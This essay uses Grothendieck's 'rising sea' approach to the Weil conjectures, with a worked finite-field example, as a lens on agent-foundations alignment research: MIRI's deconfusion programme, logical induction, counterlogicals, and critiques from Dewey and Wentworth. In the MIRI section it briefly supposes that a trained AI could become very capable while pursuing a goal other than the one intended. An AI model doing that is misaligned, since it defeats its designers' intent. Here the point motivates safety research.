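# Grothendieck's "rising sea" as a model for foundational alignment research

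## What is the "rising sea", and how did it work in mathematics?

The mathematician Alexander Grothendieck (1928–2014) used the image of a "rising sea" to describe how he worked. Faced with a hard problem, he built general theory around it until the solution was easy. The work he did this way in the 1950s and 1960s remade algebraic geometry, the study of the shapes that polynomial equations describe.

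Some people who work on AI safety now use the same image. They are trying to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Prosaic alignment is alignment research on AI systems built with present methods, and it is mostly experimental. Researchers in agent foundations look for mathematical accounts of agency, reasoning and goals that are meant to hold for any capable AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls its own programme "deconfusion", meaning research that aims to make it possible to think about a topic without talking nonsense. The comparison with Grothendieck comes mostly from researchers in agent foundations. How useful it is depends on what he did and why it worked.

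### The nut and the sea

The image comes from *Récoltes et Semailles* ("Harvests and Sowings"), the memoir Grothendieck wrote in the mid-1980s, long after he had left professional mathematics. The English translation that follows is from *The Rising Sea*, by the philosopher Colin McLarty (2003).

A theorem, in Grothendieck's picture, is a nut, and the mathematician wants the flesh inside. One way in is the hammer and chisel: "put the cutting edge of the chisel against the shell and strike hard", and try again at other points until the shell cracks. The other way is to leave the nut in water, rub it now and then, and wait weeks or months until the pressure of a hand will open it. Grothendieck then adds a picture that had come to him only a few weeks earlier. The unknown thing is a stretch of hard ground by the shore, and the sea comes in so quietly that "nothing seems to happen, nothing moves",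 until water surrounds the ground on every side. By the end, "some more or less vast theory" has dissolved the theorem and gone well beyond it. (The French, *la mer qui monte*, means first of all a rising tide, and some translators put it that way.)

The waiting involves preparation. Allyn Jackson's 2004 biographical article *Comme Appelé du Néant* quotes the Berkeley mathematician Arthur Ogus on the working rule behind the image: if what you want to prove doesn't already look almost obvious, you aren't ready to work on it and should prepare the way first.

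Timothy Gowers's essay *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, from around 2000, draws a broader distinction between theory-builders and problem-solvers. He thinks most mathematicians see some truth in both "we solve problems in order to understand mathematics" and "we understand mathematics in order to solve problems", but differ in which they would put first. He calls it ridiculous to suppose that anyone does only one kind of work. His own example of a theory-builder is Michael Atiyah. The philosopher David Corfield, in a 2007 blog post with the same title, put Grothendieck's algebraic geometry at the head of a list of exemplary theory-building.

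Gowers also thinks that the right approach depends on the subject. In graph theory, the study of networks of dots and lines, nobody makes progress just by trying to understand graphs better. Graphs are easy to understand, and the interesting problems are open because the known techniques do not fit them. Anyone who wants to apply Grothendieck's method to a new field has to ask whether that field is like graph theory in this respect.

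### A counting problem

The best test of the method was a set of conjectures that André Weil published in 1949. They are about counting, and a small example illustrates most of the ideas.

Take the equation $y^2 = x^3 + x + 1$, and suppose that the only numbers are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Add and multiply as usual, but keep only the remainder on division by 5, so that 3 + 4 = 2 and 3 × 3 = 4. Mathematicians call this system the field with 5 elements. It is small enough to try everything:

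| x | x³ + x + 1 | values of y that work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1, 4 |
| 1 | 3 | none |
| 2 | 1 | 1, 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1, 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 2, 3 |

That makes 8 solutions. Geometers add one more point "at infinity", which closes the curve up, and so the count is 9.

Now enlarge the number system. None of the five numbers has 2 as its square, so throw in a new number √2 and allow every combination $a + b\sqrt{2}$. The result is a field with 25 elements. One could find the solutions in it by testing all 625 pairs $(x, y)$, but there is no need. For a curve of this kind, the number of points over the field with $5^s$ elements is

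$$N_s = 5^s + 1 - (\alpha^s + \beta^s),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are two fixed complex numbers whose product is 5. The count already made gives $9 = 5 + 1 - (\alpha + \beta)$, so $\alpha + \beta = -3$. Then

$$\alpha^2 + \beta^2 = (\alpha + \beta)^2 - 2\alpha\beta = 9 - 10 = -1,$$

and $N_2 = 25 + 1 + 1 = 27$. The same arithmetic gives 108 points over the field with 125 elements, and so on without end. A single count over five numbers fixes all the others.

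Solving for $\alpha$ and $\beta$ gives $(-3 \pm \sqrt{-11})/2$, and both have absolute value $\sqrt{5}$. The count over a field with $q$ elements therefore differs from $q + 1$ by at most $2\sqrt{q}$.

Mathematicians knew all this for curves before 1949, much of it through Weil himself. His conjectures said that something similar holds for (smooth, closed-up) shapes of every dimension. To state them he packed all the counts into one function, the zeta function:

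$$Z(t) = \exp\left(\sum_{s \ge 1} N_s \frac{t^s}{s}\right).$$

For the example, it is $(1 + 3t + 5t^2)/\big((1 - t)(1 - 5t)\big)$. The table below gives each conjecture, what it means for this curve, and who proved it for shapes in general.

| Conjecture | In the example | General proof |
|---|---|---|
| Rationality: the zeta function is one polynomial divided by another | (1 + 3t + 5t²) over (1 − t)(1 − 5t) | Bernard Dwork, 1960; Grothendieck by a different route, mid-1960s |
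| Functional equation: the numbers in the counting formula pair off | α × β = 5 and 1 × 5 = 5 | Grothendieck's school, mid-1960s |
| Link to topology: the degrees of the polynomials count the holes in the corresponding complex shape | degrees 1, 2, 1 | Grothendieck's school, mid-1960s |
| "Riemann hypothesis": the numbers have exactly prescribed sizes | α and β have absolute value √5 | Pierre Deligne, 1974 |

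Dwork proved rationality before étale cohomology, the theory Grothendieck was building for the purpose, was ready. He used p-adic analysis, a kind of calculus in which two numbers are close if a high power of a prime divides their difference. His proof matters because it shows that the general theory was not the only way to approach the problem, even though that theory went much further once it existed.

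### Why anyone suspected topology

If $x$ and $y$ range over the complex numbers, the solutions of $y^2 = x^3 + x + 1$ form the surface of a doughnut. Topologists describe a surface by its Betti numbers, which count its holes in each dimension. For a doughnut they are 1, 2 and 1, because it is in one piece, has two independent loops (one around the ring, one around the tube) and encloses one hollow. The counting formula has the same pattern, with one term equal to 1, two terms in $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and one term $5^s$, even though a smooth surface and a list of nine points seem unrelated.

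Weil saw a possible explanation for this. In ordinary topology, the Lefschetz fixed point theorem applies to a map from a space to itself. It gives the number of points that the map leaves in place, using only what the map does to the space's holes. Counting solutions over a finite field is also a problem of counting fixed points. Raising a number to the fifth power leaves it unchanged exactly when it belongs to the field with 5 elements. So the map that raises both coordinates to the fifth power (the Frobenius map) fixes the 9 points of the example and no others, and applying it twice fixes the 27.

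Suppose that the finite-field curve had holes like the doughnut's, and that Lefschetz's theorem applied to them. The one piece would contribute 1, the two loops $-(\alpha + \beta)$, and the hollow 5. Applying the map $s$ times would raise each number to the power $s$, which would give the formula. McLarty notes that, given such a theory, the remaining work amounts to two graduate exercises in linear algebra, which Serge Lang printed in his textbook *Algebra*.

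No such theory existed. Points over a finite field are isolated, with no nearness between them and no path for a loop to follow. McLarty adds that in 1949 nobody had even defined these "spaces" precisely.

### What Grothendieck built

Jean-Pierre Serre explained the conjectures to Grothendieck around 1955 in the language of cohomology, a procedure that takes a space and returns algebraic data about its holes. In these terms, the task was to find a cohomology that works on Weil's scattered points.

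Grothendieck began far from the problem. Topologists computed cohomology with sheaves, which attach algebraic data to each region of a space. Grothendieck later compared sheaves to metre sticks for measuring the space. Algebraists had a cohomology of groups that looked similar but used different methods. In a 1957 paper, Grothendieck listed the few properties that both used and showed that anything with those properties has a cohomology. According to McLarty, the paper turned a few pages of existing definitions into 102 pages of general theory, which many readers thought disproportionate. But with this theory, he knew how the cohomology of Weil's spaces would be computed before anyone knew what the sheaves on them would be.

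The next step was a new kind of space, called a scheme. A scheme can be built from any number system with addition and multiplication, by taking as its "points" certain sets of numbers called prime ideals. For the ordinary whole numbers, these points are, in effect, the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, plus one extra point that stands for the rational numbers. An equation with whole-number coefficients defines a single scheme lying over all these points. The nine-point curve is the slice over 5, and the doughnut comes from the slice over the extra point. Because both now came from the same scheme, mathematicians could compare their holes directly.

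Étale cohomology provided a way to define holes in a curve over a finite field. Ordinary topology studies a space through its open regions, but such a curve has too few useful ones. Building on an idea of Serre's about coverings, Grothendieck also allowed other spaces to be used in place of open regions, provided they lie over the curve in clean sheets, without folds or pinches. These spaces provide enough structure to detect loops. In the example, étale cohomology has dimensions 1, 2 and 1, and the Frobenius map acts on the middle part through the numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Grothendieck, Michael Artin and others developed the theory in seminars in the early 1960s and proved a version of the Lefschetz theorem for it, which led to the first three rows of the table.

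This is the part of the story that fits the image of the rising sea, because the definitions look remote from the problem, each step is undramatic, and at the end the counting formula is nearly a tautology.

### Deligne's last step

The remaining conjecture, on the sizes of the numbers, did not follow in the same way. Grothendieck proposed further general statements, the "standard conjectures", that would imply it. They say, roughly, that certain features of a shape's cohomology come from actual geometric pieces of the shape, and that the way those pieces intersect obeys a positivity rule. As in his earlier work, he planned to solve the problem by proving something more general.

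Nobody could prove them. Deligne, Grothendieck's former student, avoided needing them by using what McLarty calls an "elegant but difficult geometric argument". He relied on étale cohomology throughout, but also used a trick from Robert Rankin's 1939 work on modular forms, a rather different part of mathematics. If you can show that a number like $\alpha$ is at most the right size times some fixed error factor, and that the corresponding bounds hold for $\alpha^2$, $\alpha^4$, $\alpha^6$ and so on with the same error factor, then taking higher and higher roots brings that factor as close to 1 as you like, so $\alpha$ is at most the right size.

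The economist Steve Landsburg, on his blog The Big Questions, describes this as immersing the problem in Grothendieck's sea and then, at the last minute, reaching for a chisel. He adds that Grothendieck never forgave Deligne, but warns that he is passing on history as he heard it from participants, so the personal part deserves some caution. The mathematical part agrees with McLarty's account.

More than fifty years later, the standard conjectures are still open in general. *Incidence equivalence, a survey* (July 2026) describes some of them as unproved even over the complex numbers, where the positivity statement is a theorem. *The Tate conjecture for abelian fourfolds over finite fields* (August 2026) completed the proof of all of them for one special family of four-dimensional shapes. *On the Hodge conjecture for hyper-Kähler varieties of generalized Kummer type* (October 2026) still treats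 the conjectures as unproved.

*The Tate Conjecture in Positive Characteristic*, a preprint of 24 November by Yunhao Sun (2026), also treats the standard conjectures as unproven, since they would follow from a construction that nobody has yet managed. It presents a proof of the Tate conjecture over finite fields, itself a famous problem. If the proof is correct, one of the standard conjectures follows over finite fields, but not the rest.

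The "rising sea" approach seems to have provided most of what was needed to prove the Weil conjectures, but not all of it. If everyone had kept to Grothendieck's plan, the last of the conjectures might well be unproved today.

### Serre's doubt

Serre asked Grothendieck about the method's limits in a 1986 letter, which Landsburg quotes with some omissions. Serre grants that the method works "for topological vector spaces or algebraic geometry at least", but adds, "It is not so clear for number theory." (Grothendieck wrote his doctoral thesis on topological vector spaces, the infinite-dimensional spaces of modern analysis.) Serre asks whether Grothendieck had come to see, around 1968 to 1970, that the rising tide was "powerless against this type of question", which needed a different style that Grothendieck did not like. Landsburg knows of no reply.

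Serre's suggestion is only one possible explanation of why Grothendieck left mathematics. Jackson connects Grothendieck's 1970 resignation from the Institut des Hautes Études Scientifiques, near Paris, to a quarrel over military funding, and describes his growing absorption in politics. The suggestion carries more weight as a judgement about the method, because Serre had watched it more closely than almost anyone.

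Serre doubted the method's use in number theory, but it suited the Weil conjectures, even though they are about whole-number equations. Weil had already linked the counting problem to geometry, where Grothendieck's methods were strongest, by strongly hinting that it was really about the shape of a space.

### What the method had to work with

Grothendieck started with several advantages, including Weil's hint. The target was also exact, so anyone who proposed a new cohomology could check whether it gave 1, 2, 1 for a curve like the one above and whether the fixed-point formula held.

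Before the Second World War, Wolfgang Krull lectured in Paris on a geometry whose points were the prime ideals of any ring, which is close to the central idea of schemes. The audience laughed, and he dropped it. McLarty tentatively suggests that Krull had generalised because it was possible, and that such a theory could perhaps survive only once there were problems like Weil's to apply it to.

Thousands of pages of abstraction could easily have drifted away from anything true or useful, but others could check each theorem along the way, and any new theory had to reproduce Weil's known results on curves. Gowers quotes an interview in which Atiyah, himself a theory-builder, complained about people who develop whole areas of mathematics in the abstract and cannot say what they are for. Rigour alone does not prevent that, but Grothendieck also had a target.

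Grothendieck also had exceptional help. He said that most of his ideas from 1955 to 1970 originated with Serre, and McLarty takes this to include every major step towards the Weil conjectures. Yet Grothendieck classed Serre as a hammer-and-chisel mathematician. The most famous case of the rising sea was thus a long collaboration between mathematicians with different styles, and a third completed it using the hammer-and-chisel approach. By Landsburg's account, their seminar met ten hours a day, five days a week, for over a decade, and Jean Dieudonné, himself an eminent mathematician, was at his desk by five in the morning to edit the drafts.

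The role of Grothendieck's talent is harder to assess, but the people who were there thought it was decisive. Nicholas Katz told Jackson that the same approach "in less gifted hands" mostly produces sterile generalities, and that Grothendieck "somehow knew what general things to think about". John Tate similarly said that Grothendieck stripped away just enough that what remained was neither a special case nor a vacuum. Nobody has turned this skill at choosing the right level of generality into a procedure.

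Nineteen years passed between Serre's explanation and Deligne's paper, and twenty-five between Weil's conjectures and the last proof. David Ruelle, a colleague at the institute, remembered Grothendieck working on the foundations of algebraic geometry twelve hours a day, seven days a week, for ten years. Ruelle estimated that Grothendieck had then finished level −1 and was working on level 0 of a building that would need about ten levels.

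## How do alignment researchers use the comparison?

Alignment researchers mention Grothendieck rarely and usually in passing. Most explicit references are on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the early writing on alignment, and most of those are about what sort of person he was. The longer arguments for building theory first come from MIRI, which mostly draws on other episodes in the history of science.

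### Grothendieck on LessWrong

Grothendieck's images of the nut and the sea had appeared on LessWrong by June 2012, in a draft essay called *Three Intellectual Temperaments*. The essay sorts mathematicians into birds, who look for unifying concepts, frogs, who solve particular problems, and beavers, who like algorithms. (The birds and frogs come from the physicist Freeman Dyson, the beavers from the mathematician Doron Zeilberger.) It presents McLarty's account of Grothendieck's two styles as another version of the split between birds and frogs. When a reader asked what the essay was for, the author said it was meant to make people aware of how differently very able thinkers work, and didn't mention AI. But on 7 June 2012 somebody linked to the draft in a discussion about building a team for "Friendly AI", an older name for roughly what is now called alignment.

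In 2018 the blogger drossbucket posted *Two types of mathematician*, a longer list of such divisions that starts with Henri Poincaré in 1905. Drossbucket thought Grothendieck might not fit either type, but included him for a passage in *Récoltes et Semailles* that isn't about the sea. In it, Grothendieck recalls that many of his contemporaries were quicker than he was but stayed within a context others had set. He attributes his own difference to "the capacity to be alone". One reader later wrote that they had referred to this passage many times and thought it was reason enough to promote the whole post.

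The essayist Henrik Karlsson comes closest to explaining the method, which he compares to studying the soil and the light before planting a garden. He calls going this deep "a luxury you can gift yourself if you have time".

Karlsson drew a different lesson from Grothendieck's life in another essay, on solitude and new ideas, which also appeared on LessWrong. He argues that three years of working alone in Montpellier taught Grothendieck to stay with his own confusion, and that his gift for finding questions set him apart more than his gift for answering them. A staff member at Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, liked the idea and wanted to foster this kind of genius to avert existential risk, but admitted that it was hard to combine open curiosity with problems that seemed so urgent.

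A reader who knew the mathematics objected to what Karlsson said about questions and answers. The reader pointed out that Grothendieck ran his seminar for nine years, did large parts of the groundwork himself, and wrote most of the published foundations with help from Dieudonné. The reader added that Grothendieck had a goal in view, recalling his description of a country he explored down to the smallest cottage, with the Weil conjectures as its capital, always visible on the horizon. According to the reader, a programme sketched in the 1980s was the only work in which Grothendieck mainly raised questions for other people to work on.

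The history of the Weil conjectures supports the reader's point, which matters to anyone who wants to borrow Grothendieck's method. Solitude and patience are fairly easy to imitate, but they don't provide a distant goal to work toward.

The mathematician Daniel Murfet, who now studies how neural networks learn, named his website of notes on Grothendieck's kind of geometry "The Rising Sea", according to the mathematics wiki nLab.

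### The argument for theory-builders

Gowers's distinction appears in a discussion of what kind of researcher suits AI safety. One forum writer says the field needs theory-builders more than problem-solvers because it has not yet settled on its main questions. In the writer's view, nearly every researcher has a different idea of what is fundamental, so the most useful work clarifies what the problems are.

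Somebody replied that such work must have very slow feedback. The writer agreed, but pointed out that problem-solvers can also wait years, as Andrew Wiles did with Fermat's Last Theorem. The difference is when other people can see the value of the work. Everyone knew that Fermat's Last Theorem was worth proving, so the only doubt was whether Wiles could do it. People recognise the value of theory-building "at the end", when the theory exists, works and captures something interesting.

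The forum writer's description fits agent foundations well but Grothendieck rather badly. Weil's conjectures were famous before Grothendieck started, so his readers had a reason to put up with so much general theory. If the forum writer is right, alignment theorists have a harder job than Grothendieck did, because they don't know in advance which theory would count as a success.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work on agent foundations at MIRI, named Grothendieck directly in 2026. He was commenting on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a post by a mathematician whose colleagues were leaving for AI companies. Another commenter had suggested organising the open problems in alignment so that mathematicians could work on them. Benson-Tilsen did not think this would work, because in his experience nobody can simply point newcomers at the parts of the problem that matter. People seem unwilling,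 he wrote, to "plant difficult questions and let them grow over time", or to keep their central ideas provisional for years while still making progress. Then comes a parenthesis, most of it the words "something something", which mentions Grothendieck, Peter Scholze and "staring at conceptual foundations". (Scholze is a German mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 2018 and has rebuilt the foundations of parts of geometry.)

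Benson-Tilsen makes the remark half in jest, as one guess among several. He also suggests that alignment researchers may be overconfident or not clever enough, or that he may be deluded himself. He is gloomy about how much theory remains to be done, and would rather see mathematicians work on increasing human intelligence. His remark reflects the temperament he thinks the work needs, but it isn't evidence that someone with that temperament would succeed.

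### MIRI and deconfusion

MIRI made its case for theory at much greater length in a research update signed by Nate Soares (2018), then its executive director. The research was meant to clear up confusions, so that whoever eventually built a safe AI system could see the problem properly. Soares did not expect the results to tell engineers directly how to build one.

Soares's example is infinity. As a ten-year-old, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides, which seems to give 8 = 0. He says the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By age 20 he could think about infinity coherently, though he was not a better mathematician than they were. Georg Cantor and others had since worked out the right concepts, and Soares could learn them.

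Soares thinks AI is in a pre-Cantor state, and that this is dangerous because people can build a powerful AI without understanding it. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans enjoy ice cream and use birth control. Training an AI to pursue some target could similarly produce a very capable system that pursues something else. To prevent this, researchers would need precise notions of "optimization" and of "aiming" it, and Soares says he has to be careful to avoid talking nonsense when he explains either.

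Soares gives an example of where he gets stuck. Some of the dangers of AI seem to arise only when a system reasons about the real world, and a Go program reasons only about a Go board. But a hunter-gatherer who believes the forest is full of spirits is reasoning about the real world in the relevant sense, even though the spirits don't exist. Soares could not say exactly why that counts and reasoning about a Go board doesn't.

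Much of MIRI's work at the time concerned what it called embedded agency. Standard models put an agent outside its environment, like a player looking down at a board. A real AI system is part of the world, is much smaller than the world, and has to reason about itself. MIRI wanted to know what good reasoning looks like for such a system. It had also begun to write software to test its intuitions, so the programme was not purely mathematical.

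The 2018 update does not mention Grothendieck. Soares's main historical examples are Archimedes, who could solve some calculus problems long before anyone could teach calculus, and Michael Faraday, whose hundreds of pages of notes on electromagnetism James Clerk Maxwell turned into a few equations. In a separate forum post, Soares listed Grothendieck with Newton, Laplace, Hamilton and Einstein among people who went in their own direction and whom later generations followed. He was describing how fields begin and did not discuss the rising sea.

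Still, Soares expects some confusions to clear up only after others have, and thinks alignment might look much easier once somebody has stated it precisely. This is quite close to Grothendieck's approach of waiting for the sea to rise around a problem. But Soares also writes that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle", and that nobody yet knows how to name this one. Grothendieck, by contrast, was working on conjectures that Weil had already stated precisely.

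The two programmes also differed in openness. In the same update, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Soares worried that the results might help people build more powerful AI, and he thought researchers would think more freely in private. He wrote that early scientific work has often come from solitary or isolated people. He accepted that MIRI would get less useful criticism from outside. This approach fits Grothendieck's capacity to be alone, but he did much of his work towards proving the Weil conjectures in a seminar whose members could tell him when he was wrong.

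### Four ways theory might help

Even people who favour this research disagree about what it is for. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, sorted the arguments into four. (The phrase "highly reliable agent designs" is an older label for much of MIRI's work on agent foundations.)

| Argument | What the theory has to do | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Shed some light on how AI systems could fail | It might do more to make AI powerful than to make it safe |
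| Deconfusion | Make people much less confused about agency, with or without an exact theory | Other research does this too, and an inexact theory may not help |
| Precise specification | Let people build at least one advanced AI that they understand | Good reasoning may be too messy for an exact theory, or the theory may be too costly to use |
| Prediction | Say roughly how any advanced AI will behave, however people built it | The same as for precise specification, with a more demanding target |

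The argument from incidental utility is the only modest one. Anyone who makes one of the other arguments is claiming that foundational research is the most important kind of safety research, and that smarter-than-human AI can't be aligned without it.

Precise specification needs a theory that lets us understand and predict how at least one AI system will act, while prediction needs a theory that does this for every AI system. In practice, a theory that covers only one system helps only if AI companies agree to build that system. A theory that covers every system would also work on the ones they build anyway.

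Rice and Manheim found no one at MIRI who argued for prediction, though critics seemed to attribute that view to MIRI. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, does aim for prediction. He compares the theory he wants to statistical mechanics, the physics of large collections of particles. In principle, quantum mechanics determines how a gas behaves, but in practice nobody can use it to predict much about the gas without the higher-level theory. Abram Demski of MIRI expects that people will at some point be able to build agents "from the ground up", which is closer to precise specification.

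Much of the dispute is about how exact a theory of reasoning can be. Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if people can build at least two further levels of abstraction on top of it, and imprecise if they can build at most one. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thinks MIRI's theories will always be imprecise in this sense. Daniel Dewey, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, doubted that even an exact theory would help. He pointed to AIXI and Solomonoff induction, mathematical models of an ideal agent and an ideal predictor, which don't seem to have been applicable to real AI systems.

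By that definition Grothendieck's theory was extremely precise. General cohomology supported étale cohomology, which supported a fixed-point theorem, which gave the counting formula. A small error in an early step would have ruined every later one. The comparison therefore suits people who hope for precise specification or prediction. It gives less support to the deconfusion argument, which MIRI mostly relied on in 2018, because a much vaguer theory might be enough for deconfusion. Faraday and Maxwell are a better precedent for that argument, so Soares probably chose his examples well.

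### A test case: logical induction

Logical induction is a good case for testing the comparison because many useful properties follow from one general definition. Soares lists it among MIRI's successes but doesn't mention Grothendieck, so the comparison here is not his.

The result concerns uncertainty about mathematics. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows logically from what it believes. Every digit of pi follows from the definition of pi, so the theory requires the probability that a far-off digit is 7 to be either 0% or 100%. A sensible person who has not computed the digit would say 10%. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Soares and two colleagues, explains how a reasoner could arrive at such probabilities for mathematical claims in general.

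The reasoner sets prices in an imaginary market for mathematical statements. Each day it posts a price between $0 and $1 for every statement, and the price serves as its probability. A share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A slow but reliable theorem-prover keeps adding to a list of proved statements. Traders are computer programs that buy and sell shares based on the prices. A trader is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

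Write $T_i$ for a trader's deals on day $i$ and $D_n$ for the list of statements proved by day $n$. Let $W$ be any way of labelling statements true or false that is logically consistent with $D_n$, and let $W(T)$ be what the deals $T$ are worth, after costs, if those labels are right. The trader exploits the market if the set of values

$$\{\,W(T_1 + \dots + T_n) : n \ge 1,\ W \text{ consistent with } D_n\,\}$$

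has a lower limit but no upper limit. In words, the trader risks a fixed sum at most and stands to gain without end. The definition of a logical inductor is then a single condition: no efficient trader can exploit its prices.

Now take the digits of pi. Suppose that each day the market prices the statement "this far-off digit of pi is a 7" for a new digit, so far out that the theorem-prover will not reach it for a long time. If the price is always 15 cents, a trader can sell shares. On a hundred digits it takes in $15 and eventually pays out about $10. If the price is always 6 cents, it can buy instead, spending $6 to collect about $10. As long as it waits for old bets to settle before making many new ones, its possible losses stay limited while its winnings grow forever. A market that no efficient trader can exploit must therefore settle near 10 cents. When the theorem-prover finally reaches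 a particular digit, the price of that statement moves towards $0 or $1. (The argument assumes that no efficient program can predict these digits better than chance, which most mathematicians would expect but nobody has proved.)

You can prove other properties that people wanted in the same way, by describing for each one a trader who would get rich if it failed.

| Property | The trader who would profit otherwise |
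|---|---|
| The price of each statement settles down | If it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, buy at 40 and sell at 60 |
| In the limit, prices obey the laws of probability | If a statement and its negation always cost 90 cents together, buy both and collect $1 |
| Prices recognise patterns of provable statements before the proofs arrive | If a program can list such statements and the market keeps pricing them at 80 cents, buy each one and wait |
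| A statement that nobody can refute never sinks to probability zero | If it did, buy one share at 50 cents, one at 25, one at 12½ and so on: the total cost stays under $1, but the possible payout has no limit |

The condition also implies that a logical inductor learns to estimate its own current prices, a small step towards an agent that can reason about itself.

There are infinitely many efficient traders, so it is not obvious that any market could meet the condition. The proof limits each trader's budget, combines the traders into one giant trader, and uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to find prices each day at which the giant trader can gain almost nothing.

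This looks like a small rising sea. Earlier in 2016, MIRI researchers had published separate papers on two halves of the problem, one about logical relations between statements and one about statistical patterns like those in the digits of pi. The trader condition dealt with both. It also generalised an argument that Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti made in the 1920s and 1930s, that anyone whose betting odds break the laws of probability can be made to lose money for certain. "Logical Induction" extends this argument to bettors with limited computing power. Most of the proofs follow the pattern in the table, though some are harder than it suggests because the trader has to limit its possible losses.

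Logical induction leaves nearly all of the work of alignment still to do. Most of its guarantees hold only in the long run, so a logical inductor can assign unreasonable probabilities for any finite length of time. The algorithm in the paper is also far too slow to use. The theory covers beliefs, but not how an agent should choose between actions, what would have happened if it had chosen differently, or how anyone could give it one goal instead of another.

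Soares modestly describes logical induction as "at least a clue" about why people say "probably" in mathematics, and notes that machine-learning researchers don't use it and were never supposed to. He values it because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of the subject. Rice and Manheim's term for this kind of progress is deconfusion. When Grothendieck was looking for his cohomology, mathematicians knew that the remaining steps would be a fixed-point theorem and some linear algebra. Nobody has written a similar list of the steps from logical induction to an aligned AI.

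## Can theory make progress when the problem is not yet well defined?

Grothendieck had a precise target in the Weil conjectures, and other people could check his proofs along the way. There is no such target for aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, because nobody has produced an agreed formal statement of what success would mean. A theorist could spend ten years developing a general account of agency whose theorems are all true but don't apply to the AI systems people actually build.

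### Vague problems and hard ones

One commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* thinks many problems in agent foundations are "either ill-defined or too hard to be tractable". A working mathematician who sometimes thinks about these problems felt the same way.

The hard ones often involve proofs about computer programs. For instance, early work on "tiling agents" was about how an AI could prove that a successor it had designed would be safe. Programs are so varied that it is difficult to prove much about them in general. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will ever stop. The commenter says that fields like this advance only where there is enough structure to work with.

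This half of the objection may be getting weaker. The same post describes amateurs getting proofs from AI systems that would make a mathematician's career. But an AI needs a precise statement to prove, so it is less help with the vague problems.

The commenter's example of a vague problem is counterlogicals, which are claims about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. They come up as soon as a program has to make a choice. Suppose a program must take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It always does the same thing in the same situation, so which note it takes is a mathematical fact about the program, just as 7 × 8 = 56 is a mathematical fact. If it takes the $10, we want to explain why this was the better choice by saying what would have happened if it had taken the $5. But "this program takes the $5" is then a false mathematical statement, and in ordinary logic anything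 follows from a falsehood, so "if it takes the $5, it gets a million dollars" is just as true as "if it takes the $5, it gets $5".

We want the first of these and not the second, but there is no accepted general rule for picking it out. The problem can even affect what the program does. If it proved "if I take the $10, I get nothing", it would take the $5, and the statement would then be true because it never took the $10.

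The commenter calls counterlogicals "nonexistent objects" and says that even listing the properties they should have would take philosophical progress. The cohomology theory Grothendieck wanted did not exist when he started either, but he could list the properties it needed because a similar theory already worked for ordinary shapes such as the doughnut. It is hard to name a neighbouring subject where reasoning from false mathematics already works well enough to provide such a list for counterlogicals.

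Still, vague problems sometimes become exact. Uncertainty about mathematics was similarly vague until logical induction gave it a definition. The commenter agrees that progress is possible, but wants researchers to state the problems in a form that they can solve and that still matters for AI. Doing both is difficult, and although logical induction put its problem in a solvable form, it has not yet mattered for AI.

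### Theory without feedback

Even if theorists solved their problems, they would need some way to tell whether the solutions apply to real AI systems. In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who then led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, questioned whether MIRI's solutions would. He looked for cases where a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system, and found none. He reasoned that if the approach were going to work on advanced systems, some of it should already work on existing ones.

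Dewey also gave weight to what outside experts thought. The year before, seven computer science professors and a graduate student had helped review five of MIRI's papers, and Open Philanthropy tentatively concluded from the reviews that the work had little potential to reduce the risks from AI. Dewey recognised that experts can overlook good work. For example, he thought MIRI's decision theory was a real advance in philosophy, though few professional philosophers had taken it up. He put the chance that a mature version of MIRI's theory would significantly help at about 20% if people did little other alignment research, and at about 10% once he allowed for the other research.

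These numbers are nearly ten years old, and Dewey warned that parts of his assessment would probably turn out to be wrong. But much of his remaining hope depended on advanced AI looking quite different from the machine learning of 2017. The strongest systems today are still neural networks that learn from large amounts of data, so by his reasoning the chance should now be lower.

A survey talk on agent foundations at a Tokyo university ended with a similar complaint. The speaker argued that if these theories hold for any agent, people should be able to ask whether ChatGPT uses something like logical induction to work out an answer. The speaker had seen little work of this kind beyond papers that asked language models how they would decide in a philosophical puzzle.

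So far, deep learning has advanced more by experiment than by theory. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, notes that classical learning theories often fail to explain why neural networks work as well as they do. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, compares AI with steam engines and draws the lesson that people needed a science of the engines to prevent disasters. The comparison also gives some support to those who doubt that theory can progress before the problem is well defined, since scientists already had engines to study while they worked out the theory.

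### Looking under the streetlight

John Wentworth (2024) thinks a preference for quick results has damaged the field. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he compares most alignment researchers to the drunk in the old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

Wentworth imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when something has fooled the sensors that people rely on. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to governance work. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a judge. He gets some small results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him. When this happens across a whole field, most people end up working on whatever produces results, whether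 or not it matters. Wentworth adds that people also flinch away from a hard problem within seconds of seeing no way into it, and come up with reasons afterwards.

This is a plausible account of how a field could go wrong, but it doesn't show that alignment has gone wrong. Wentworth himself says that, under this model, the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones, and he doesn't try to persuade readers who think they are. His argument is also hard to use for choosing between theorists, because somebody who works for ten years without visible results may be doing what Grothendieck did or may be making no progress.

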